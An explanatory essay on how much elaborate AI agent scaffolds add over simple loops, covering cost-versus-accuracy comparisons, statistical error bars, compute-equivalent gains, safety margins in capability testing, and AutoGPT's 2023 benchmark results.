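# Do elaborate agent scaffolds add much over simple baselines? The evidence

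## What an agent scaffold is and what counts as a gain

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, searching the web and editing files, and use the results to choose its next step. This software is called the agent's scaffold, also called a "harness". Scaffolds range from short programs to large systems that call a model many times to plan, delegate and check the work.

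Researchers disagree about how much elaborate scaffolds add over simple ones. The answer matters to anyone who builds or buys agents, because an elaborate scaffold can cost many times as much to run. It also matters to anyone judging what a released model could eventually do, because outsiders can keep improving the scaffold long after the developer finishes training the model.

### From one model call to an agent

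In a single call, a language model receives a prompt and returns a response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model generates more tokens, and software turns those back into text. A bare model cannot open a file or run a program, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the new prompt includes the earlier text.

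In an invented example, a Python project has a function that averages a list of numbers. The function crashes when the list is empty, which makes one of the project's tests fail. A user with only the bare model pastes in the bug report and gets back a suggested fix. If the user didn't also paste in the function, the fix is based on a guess about the code. Either way, nobody has run the tests.

In a simple loop, the scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of a tool, such as a command line. The model's first response is a request to run the failing test. The scaffold runs it, appends the error message to the prompt and calls the model again. The next three responses are requests to read the file, edit the function and rerun the test, which now passes. The fifth response contains no tool request, only a message reporting the repair, so the loop stops. Codex has the same cycle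 at its core. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, who prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions and their results.

An elaborate scaffold might handle the same bug as follows. One model call writes a plan to reproduce the failure, find the cause, repair it, and look for similar faults elsewhere. The scaffold passes each step to a separate call, a "worker", with its own prompt and only the files it needs. Another call reviews the proposed repair and returns criticism, for example that the function now returns zero for an empty list where the rest of the project expects an error, and a worker revises the code. If the tests still fail, the scaffold discards the attempt and starts over, perhaps with a note on what went wrong. It keeps such notes in a memory file for the next bug. The run ends when the repair succeeds or the scaffold reaches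 a cap on attempts or spending.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls the planner and its helpers "orchestrator-workers" and the reviewing loop "evaluator-optimizer". It advises adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. With the averaging bug, this scaffold would probably arrive at the same two-line edit after fifteen calls instead of five. The plan and the review might well be worth the extra calls when a fault runs through a dozen files.

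Simple and elaborate scaffolds differ in degree. Codex is a single loop, but it also includes a planning tool and summarises older history when the prompt approaches the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, list entries that range from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. To compare models fairly, they also keep a separate leaderboard on which every model gets a bare command line and, in their words, "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

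Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, offer a definition that covers both ends of this range. A scaffold consists of three procedures. The first, C, builds the text shown to the model from the current state of the task, where the state includes the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. The second, U, carries out the model's action, collects the result and updates the state. The third, T, determines when the run stops. With s for the state, c for the text shown, a for the action, o for the observed result, m for the model and x for the task, each step t of a run is:

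c(t) = C(s(t))

a(t) ~ m(· | c(t))

(o(t), s(t+1)) ~ U(· | s(t), a(t); x)

The sign "~" means "drawn at random from", since a model can respond differently to the same text. The steps repeat until T signals a stop. In the bug example, a plan changes what C shows the model and what U keeps, and a summary of old history is an extra model call inside U. The spending cap is part of T. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the same software more finely, into six parts, but agrees with Wang and colleagues that an agent is a pair of one model and one scaffold. A benchmark score therefore measures the pair, and crediting it to either the model or the scaffold requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

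### Four comparisons under one word

When a developer reports that scaffolding "improved" a model, the claim may rest on any of four comparisons.

One comparison is between an agent with a scaffold and the bare model. The gain can be very large on tasks such as bug fixing, where a model that cannot run the code cannot test its fixes, but a scaffold doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues gave a Google model a simple loop with access to Wikipedia. On a test of checking factual claims, the loop scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for a single call in which the model wrote out its reasoning. On questions that combine facts from several articles, the loop scored 27.4% and the single call 29.4%.

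Another comparison is between an elaborate scaffold and a simple one, which must be tested with the same model, tasks and inference budget. The inference budget is the limit on the tokens, model calls or money an agent may use on a task.

Changing that budget is a separate comparison, because extra attempts raise scores even when the design stays the same. In the Wikipedia experiment, taking the most common of 21 sampled answers, a method called self-consistency, raised the model's score on the harder questions from 29.4% to 33.4% without any tools. The effect can be much larger for coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is an upper bound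 on what five attempts would deliver in practice, because it assumes that something can pick out the successful one.

The remaining comparison is between a retrained model and the original. The agent that scored 34.4% used a model its developers had made by training an existing one further on coding. The original model scored 23.9% in the same scaffold. Even here, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, because the developers used that scaffold during the extra training. The gain also depended on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. At zero temperature, the retrained model scored 19.2%, lower than the original's 22.3%.

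The following numbers, all invented, show how far the comparisons can diverge for a single agent.

| Set-up (invented numbers) | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model, one call | $0.02 | 12% |
| Simple loop, one attempt | $0.40 | 50% |
| Simple loop, new attempt when tests fail | $1.00 | 60% |
| Elaborate scaffold | $1.00 | 60% |
| Retrained model, simple loop, one attempt | $0.40 | 62% |

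The developer of the elaborate scaffold can truthfully advertise a gain of 48 points over the bare model, or of 10 points over a simple loop. The gain is zero over a simple loop that may also spend a dollar per task. The planning and reviewing may still have helped, but plain retries helped just as much for the same money. Retraining adds 12 points to the simple loop without raising its running cost, although the training itself costs money.

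### Reading accuracy together with cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argue in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that accuracy alone cannot identify progress in agent design, even for researchers who don't care about cost. Spending more on retries can raise accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy will reward whoever spends most. Their example is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

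Their remedy is to plot each agent on a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one, so that better agents are further up and to the left. An agent lies on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for random mixtures of agents. To illustrate with the invented numbers, excluding the retrained model, suppose another scaffold costs $0.70 per task and solves 53%. No single agent in the table beats it on both counts, but a user who sent a random half of the tasks to the one-attempt loop and the rest to the loop with retries would pay $0.70 on average and solve 55%. The frontier therefore runs in straight lines between the best agents, and the 53% scaffold falls below it.

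Real charts of this kind often show that spending much more improves results very little. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, and the most expensive model run reached the frontier on only one benchmark. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold difference in cost can't all be attributed to the scaffold. Dollar charts also go out of date quickly. The price of o3, an OpenAI model in the study, had already fallen by 80% since its release. Charts of token use are more stable because they don't depend on prices, and they can look quite different. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks and on the dollar frontier for one.

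Among the 23 agents in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, scores still rose fairly consistently with cost (the rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical). But Claude Opus 5.5 at one of its middle effort settings reached 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost.

### Why a few hundred tasks leave wide error bars

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that an agent might meet, and a different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

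SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For an agent that solves half of 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval about 4.4 points on each side. For a score in the eighties on HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short programming problems, the standard error is about 3 points and the interval about 6.

The difference between two agents' scores includes the sampling error in each. On 500 tasks with scores near 50 or 60%, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the retrained model's invented lead over the elaborate scaffold, 62% to 60%, would not show that it is better. Miller recommends comparing the agents task by task, which removes the noise from some tasks being hard for every agent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' results, the margin falls to a little over 4 points. The margin grows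 if the tasks come in related groups, such as several bug reports from one project. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

An agent's score also varies between runs on the same tasks. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Few developers pay for that many. More runs also don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks, which shrinks only with more tasks.

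Published rankings regularly fail to account for these margins. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them, re-analyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes changing the prompt and temperature for one model on a 198-question science test. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not significant either. A three-point lead on a test of that size therefore does not show that one scaffold is better than another.

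### Three views of the evidence

There are three competing views of how much scaffolds and other improvements help. More than one can be true, because a scaffold can improve a lot on the bare model without improving on a simple loop.

- Gains after release are large and cheap, so that tools, prompts, scaffolds and modest further training can do for a finished model what would otherwise take a much bigger training run (its proponents measure this as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement).
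- Elaborate scaffolds add little once a simple loop, or plain retrying, gets the same inference budget.
- The value of a scaffold depends on how well it fits the model and the task, a view that gets some support from Wang and colleagues, who found no single scaffold best across five models and four kinds of medical work.

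## The view that released models can be made much stronger cheaply

The main source for the view that gains after release are large and cheap is a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Forecasters of AI progress, they point out, had concentrated on the initial training of models and paid little attention to what people do with a model afterwards. They call any technique that improves a finished model a "post-training enhancement" and distinguish five kinds:

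- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something outside itself, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives, for example by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step (known as "chain of thought").
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and select one, as self-consistency does.
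- Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

The scaffolding category is narrower than what Wang and colleagues call a scaffold, which would also include the tools, the prompts and the selection of answers.

The argument that these techniques are cheap compares their cost with that of training a model. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at around $50 million. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, that would be less than $500,000 and $5,000 respectively. Prompts and scaffolds need no training, but they can make each use of the model more expensive. A great many organisations could therefore afford to improve GPT-4, although very few could have built it.

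### Converting gains into training compute

Five extra points on a maths test and five extra points on a reading test don't represent the same amount of progress. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues ask how much more training compute would have bought the same improvement. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model that used training compute C and has no enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model that used the same compute and has the enhancement.
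3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model would reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The models should all be "compute-optimal", meaning that their developers chose the model size and training data that give the best score for a given amount of compute.

Google's PaLM models, for example, come in several sizes, including 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All of them were trained on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to size. On a set of school maths problems, chain of thought raised the 62-billion model's score by more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Matching that improvement through scale alone would therefore take at least 540/62 times the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of at least about 9. Most of the estimates are lower bounds like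 this one, because nobody has trained a model of exactly the matching size.

Where there were no such pairs, Davidson and colleagues sometimes drew a line through the scores they had. One enhancement trains a checker to judge each step of a maths solution, whereas an earlier method judged only the final answer. With the earlier method, 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points, while the new checker raised it by about 8. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

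The survey's main entries are as follows.

| Enhancement | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per use (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Fine-tunes a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | Fine-tunes a model to answer questions with a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | 1 |
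| Few-shot prompting | Puts solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Has the model reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Agents | Runs the model in LATS, a scaffold that searches a tree of attempts | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Tree of thoughts | Searches over partial lines of reasoning | No estimate | None | 100 |
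| Verification | Picks the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data cleaning | Fine-tunes on carefully processed scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | 1 |
| Learning from a teacher | Fine-tunes a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Fine-tunes a model to follow instructions, using human ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

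Epoch AI, in a summary of the same title, puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times. The very large figure for InstructGPT is a poor guide because it comes from asking people whether they preferred the kind of answer that the training had rewarded. The compute figures also leave out human labour. Training the step-by-step maths checker used about 0.001% of the original compute, but people first had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds a label.

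### What the "agents" entry compares

The entry for agents is the only one in the scaffolding category that includes a number. It covers LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). For a programming problem, LATS has the model write several candidate solutions, tests them, and asks the model to reflect on what failed. It scores the candidates using the test results and the model's judgement, then extends the most promising branches of the search tree.

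On HumanEval's short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS scored higher than GPT-4 prompted with a few solved examples. Davidson and colleagues based their estimate of the gain on the ratio of the two models' training compute. The exact figures are not public, so they used common estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 2 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5, which give a ratio of 10 and hence a gain of "over 10". They similarly estimated the extra compute needed to run LATS by counting model calls. LATS samples five candidates at each of up to eight levels of the tree and calls the model twice per candidate, once to write and once to reflect. That makes up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls, compared with one for plain prompting.

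The comparison is therefore between an elaborate scaffold with a large inference budget and a bare model with a tiny one. It supports Davidson and colleagues' claim that someone who can't train a model could still lift GPT-3.5 past GPT-4 on these problems. The factor of 80 is relative to one call to GPT-3.5, and a call to GPT-4 cost more, so the scaffold cost less than 80 times as much as the GPT-4 call. But the comparison can't show that the tree search was responsible for the improvement. GPT-3.5 might have done equally well with 80 calls in a simple loop, and Kapoor and colleagues later found that plain retrying matched LATS.

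The survey contains one estimate for LATS against a simple loop, which is not in the summary table. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 32 and LATS 71, a difference of 39 points. Under plain prompting, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with ten times the training compute. If every 15 points takes another tenfold increase, the compute-equivalent gain from LATS is 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this very uncertain because they fitted the trend to only two points. LATS also used more inference than ReAct, and neither GPT model could look anything up in the comparison that produced the 15-point gap. More training may help little with questions whose answers the model has to look up. If so, any scaffold that finds those answers will seem equivalent to an enormous amount of training.

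### Why the multipliers are fragile

Davidson and colleagues took every score from papers that introduced or tested an enhancement, and ran no experiments themselves. Researchers who write such papers have reason to choose tests on which the enhancement does well. Davidson and colleagues don't place much confidence in any individual estimate, but think the estimates are informative in aggregate.

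Davidson and colleagues' second look at chain of thought gives reason to doubt even that. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than a well-trained model using the same compute would have. This made chain of thought look better by comparison. When they repeated the calculation with newer Anthropic models on ordinary question-answering tests, chain of thought was worth a 1.2- to 2-fold increase in compute on seven of the eight tests, down from a headline value of 9. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Most of these tests involved less maths and symbol manipulation than the original ones, which probably explains part of the drop.

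A multiplier can also be large because extra training doesn't raise scores. If a model ten times bigger scores no better on some test, even a small improvement corresponds to a huge amount of compute. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on competition maths, a straight-line estimate gave a multiplier of 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues describe some of these figures as implausibly high.

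Many of the gains are narrow. Toolformer improved at arithmetic because it had a calculator, but it did not improve significantly at translation even though it had a translation system. A model with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 in one subject is therefore very different from a model trained with 20 times the compute, which would tend to be better at everything.

Many scaffolds have no multiplier. In one project, several copies of GPT-4 searched the web, wrote code for laboratory robots and synthesised chemicals. No bare model of any size could do that, so C′ can't be estimated. This supports the worried account, because the table leaves out some of the most consequential gains. It also makes the multipliers weak evidence about scaffolds in particular. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs with each other on the same tasks, but in 2023 they found little data for doing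 so.

They still expected further gains, because people had already combined enhancements successfully and replaced early ones with better ones, and larger models often benefited more than small ones. They also suspected diminishing returns, so that two enhancements that each gave a factor of 10 would together give much less than a factor of 100. Some techniques, such as taking the most common answer, may leave little room for improvement.

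### From cheap gains to a safety margin

Developers test models before release to see whether they could, for instance, help someone acquire weapons. These tests measure what a model can do with the enhancements that exist at the time. If many people can later improve the model at low cost, the result is only a lower bound on the danger. Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should test with the best enhancements available. They also suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous.

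Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had a buffer of this kind. A model passed a test task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the threshold for stronger protections if it passed half of the tasks. At a 10% success rate, someone who could recognise a success and made 20 independent attempts would get at least one about 88% of the time. Whether such a buffer is wide enough depends on how much enhancements raise the success rate on the tasks in question, which can't be calculated directly from a multiplier of training compute.

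A developer can use a smaller margin if it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can monitor customers' use and cut off risky projects. It can't do this after publishing the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Users can also fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. The case for a margin is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

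The same reasoning is also an argument against rules that apply only to large training runs, because they would not cover an enhancement that uses a thousandth of the original compute. Bengio and colleagues raise a related problem with thresholds based on training compute, since developers can now improve results by using more compute when the model answers.

Their report is the second in a series and describes a shift since the first edition, of January 2025. Earlier progress came largely from bigger models with more data and compute for initial training, while recent progress has come increasingly from post-training techniques and extra computation when the model is used. This partly fits the worried account. But AI companies do much of this post-training before release, for example by training models to reason at length. It shows that a finished base model can be improved a lot, but not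 that outsiders can get the same improvement from a scaffold.

The report's examples of distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's outputs, are closer to the cheap gains that Davidson and colleagues describe. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs from R1, its reasoning model, and other researchers have got good results with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads existing abilities quickly, but it needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't by itself take a model beyond the best ones available.

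AI companies have adopted safety margins unevenly. By the end of 2025, twelve of them had published or updated "frontier safety frameworks", which set out what they will do as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in the buffers they leave between test results and thresholds. Google's framework includes early-warning tests with "alert thresholds". In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because the models had triggered early warnings, or because the companies couldn't rule out that further testing would show a dangerous ability. This is a safety margin, but the stated worry was what more testing might find in the models rather than what later enhancements might add to them.

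Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins, since dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and that companies should revisit their safeguards over time, because better scaffolding can make an unchanged model more dangerous. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Without such a definition, an outsider can't tell whether a margin is large enough. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

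### The argument from an "overhang" of unused ability

Some people concerned about AI risk make a broader argument that doesn't depend on any particular set of measurements. They argue that current models have an overhang, meaning abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. After GPT-3 came out, users took years to discover most of what it could do. Companies now move on to the next model before they have explored the last one, so the overhang should be large. If so, a company that promises to stop at a certain level of ability may find that its models passed that level some time ago.

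In 2025, critics of this argument replied that the overhang had probably stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. Companies now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes. That should already bring out most of what the model can do on similar tasks with a similar inference budget. One critic guessed that a far larger budget might give a model the abilities of those six to twelve months in the future, but at an impractical cost.

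Critics also asked for a concrete example of a useful task that today's models fail but could complete with a better scaffold. Supporters of the view replied with a list of methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and sampling, and added that few people three years earlier could have named the techniques in use now. That is reasonable, since undiscovered techniques are hard to name, but it doesn't help determine whether models have a lot of untapped capability or only a little. A more useful proposal is to take the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago, apply every enhancement invented since, and see whether they reach today's level.

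Critics and defenders disagreed less about work that is harder to check automatically. Companies have put much more effort into coding than into tasks such as running a small shop or operating a graphical desktop, and several critics accepted that models may fall short of their potential on those tasks. One critic also thought that a determined effort could get considerably more help with biological weapons from a model than it gives by default, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem. A defender of the argument added that performance on familiar tasks can't establish a firm upper limit on abilities nobody has thought to test.

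Some newer evidence suggests that the problem may not fade as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Opus model on the harder questions by as much as 28 percentage points, and the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. A test with one poorly chosen scaffold could therefore seriously underestimate a strong model. The result supports testing with several scaffolds, but all three already existed, so it doesn't show how much a future one would add.

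To choose a margin, a developer would need a forecast of that amount. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, tried to produce one by extending Davidson and colleagues' survey to estimate how fast enhancement gains grow over time. They focused on models whose weights are published or stolen, since anyone could keep improving those indefinitely. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They called for experiments, some of which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in 2024. Eli and Joel particularly wanted to know how well enhancements combine, and to measure the gains directly on tests of dangerous abilities rather than as a compute multiplier for an average task.

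## The sceptical view and its first case, AutoGPT in 2023

Sceptics about elaborate scaffolds accept that tools matter, but they doubt the value of adding planning, self-criticism, long-term memory and delegation to helper agents. They think an agent's ability comes mainly from the model, and that these additions are credited with results the model would have achieved anyway, or with more attempts.

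Sceptics argue that in many elaborate scaffolds, the planner, the worker and the critic are one model with different prompts. If the model doesn't know how to break a task down, asking it for a plan won't supply that knowledge, and a critic with the same gaps will tend to approve the same mistakes. New information comes from outside the model, such as when a test fails or a web page loads, and a simple loop already passes that on. The extra calls give the model more chances to succeed, but plain retries would too.

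A weakness of this argument is that checking is often easier than doing, so a model may notice on a second reading an error it made while writing. Dividing a long task among workers with short prompts may also help when the full history would not fit in the context window. A sceptic can accept both points and still predict that such gains are small next to those from a better model, and that they mostly disappear when a simple loop gets the same inference budget.

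Results for one scaffold with several models fit the first half of that prediction. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) introduces NIS-Agent, a scaffold for web research, and tests it on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. NIS-Agent scored 61.8% with GPT-4o, 67.9% with GPT-4.1 and 81.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A rival scaffold, Agent-KB, scored 61.2% with GPT-4.1. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the score by about 7 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 19, though about two years of progress separate GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results show that the model matters a great deal, but they don't show that planning and criticism add little, because the comparison doesn't include a simple loop.

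### How AutoGPT worked

AutoGPT was the first elaborate scaffold to reach a mass audience. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released it as free software at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It worked like this:

1. The user gives the agent a name and a goal, such as building a website for to-do lists.
2. The program sends GPT-4 the goal, a list of permitted commands, the recent history and any relevant notes from memory.
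3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with its thoughts, its reasoning, an updated plan for the project, a criticism of its own work, and one command.
4. The user approves the command, approves several steps in advance, gives feedback or quits.
5. The program carries out the command, stores the result in memory and goes back to step 2.

The commands covered searching the web, handling files, running code and generating images. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a critical review from the company Jina AI, reproduces one step by an agent with the to-do list goal. The agent planned to check for a new version of a web programming framework, update if there was one, and then start on the site. Its command was a Google search for the latest version, and it wrote "None" under "criticism".

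AutoGPT is at its core the simple loop of ReAct. It added a written plan and a self-criticism at every step, but the model produced both in the same reply as the action, so there was no separate review. It also added a long-term memory, which stored earlier steps as vectors (lists of numbers) in a database that could find the entries most similar to the current situation. The model could also start further agents and hand them subtasks, though only one at a time.

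### What its users hoped for and what they got

On 13 April 2023 Xiao reported that AutoGPT had gained 44,000 stars in seven days on GitHub, where users award stars to projects they like. About a month after the release, New Atlas' *The insane promise*, a hands-on test, put the total at more than 100,000. In October the developers raised $12 million from investors.

Early users made large claims. On 7 April one announced that AutoGPT had built a website in under three minutes and that soon nobody would need to code. New Atlas found that sites advertised this way tended to be a contact form on a coloured background. At the end of April the entrepreneur Joshua Browder reported being $217.85 better off after giving AutoGPT access to a bank account and email. Most of the money came from cancelled subscriptions and an automated complaint about in-flight Wi-Fi. Browder runs DoNotPay, a company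 that automates consumer complaints, and New Atlas suspected that the company's own software had done most of the work.

New Atlas' own attempts mostly failed. An agent told to collect campfire songs chose five, saved their lyrics and chords, and swapped one song without mentioning it. It then spent at least ten steps searching music websites for more songs without adding any. Another agent worked on a birthday card for ten minutes and produced the text it had been given plus three short bullet points. An agent looking for technology news almost immediately got stuck repeating Google searches. New Atlas also gave the song task to ordinary ChatGPT with a web extension, which very quickly returned a list with links, but none of the links worked.

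Loops were the most common complaint. Some users reported that AutoGPT was still looping after a whole night, while others found that it lost focus and left tasks half finished. GPT-4's standard context window held only about 8,000 tokens, so on a long task the model could see just the recent steps and whatever the memory search had returned. The song agent seems to have restarted a finished job because it had lost context, though New Atlas did not establish the cause. Xiao blamed the loops on AutoGPT having too few commands and GPT-4 not being good enough at dividing a problem into steps those commands could carry out, problems that a better plan format would not fix.

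Cost was another complaint. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Xiao assumed that each step filled the context window with 6,400 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, at a cost of about $0.29. A small task of 50 steps would then cost $14.40. A user who paid that much for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one, because AutoGPT could not save successful steps for reuse. Real bills could be much lower. New Atlas' song agent made 94 requests for about 45 cents, or about half a cent each. At GPT-4's prices, that buys about 160 input tokens, fewer than AutoGPT's instructions alone required, so most of the requests probably went to the cheaper GPT-3.5. If so, the song agent is a weaker test of what AutoGPT could do with GPT-4.

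The memory database is a small example of complexity without benefit. Such databases are useful for searching millions of entries quickly. Xiao pointed out that an AutoGPT run rarely produced more than a few thousand, and that a program could compare all of them in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds.

In April 2023, some observers thought it would be easy to stop agents from getting stuck in loops or distracted, and expected better prompts, memory and tools to make them much more capable. Measured results were published over the following months.

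### Results in a simulated shop and a household game

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT in two simulated environments. WebShop is a copy of an online shop with almost 1.2 million real products. The agent receives a request, such as one for a folding storage box of a certain material and size below a maximum price, and succeeds only if it buys an item that meets every requirement. ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. Yang and colleagues used 50 shopping requests and 134 games, and ran the same scaffold with four models. They compared these agents with smaller models that other researchers had trained on demonstrations of each task.

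| Agent | WebShop: right item bought | ALFWorld: games solved |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT with GPT-4 beats specially trained models. It clearly did in the household game, even with a limit of 35 steps against the trained model's 50. In the shop, it led by less than one purchase in 50 and scored lower on "reward", which gives partial credit for a near match (46 against 58). One reason for the lower score is that it bought something in only 68% of the tasks, while the trained model always bought something. A shopper might prefer the more cautious AutoGPT, since 35% of its purchases were right, compared with 23% of the trained model's.

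The experiment included neither a simple loop nor GPT-4 without a scaffold for comparison, so it can't show whether the plans and self-criticism helped. It does show that the results depended heavily on the model. In the household game, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 multiplied the success rate by more than six without any change to the scaffold. Vicuna, an openly available model, scored zero in the shop because it could not produce replies in AutoGPT's format.

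Yang and colleagues also showed the agent five suggestions from the trained model at each step in the shop, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% to 32%, or about four more correct purchases. Random suggestions cut GPT-3.5's rate from 12% to 6%. In the household game, where the trained model often repeated useless actions, its advice reduced GPT-3.5's success rate from 7.5% to 3%. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the sceptical argument that an addition helps when it gives the model good information it didn't already have.

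### Results on GAIA

The more direct test came in November 2023 with *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. Each has one short factual answer, so a program can mark it. Two more people independently answered each draft question, and Mialon and colleagues fixed or removed the questions that proved ambiguous. They published all the questions but kept the answers to 300 private.

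The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. One example is how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions have no limit on steps or tools. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find the astronaut group that person trained with, and determine which member of the group spent the least time in space.

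| System (2023) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Humans | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

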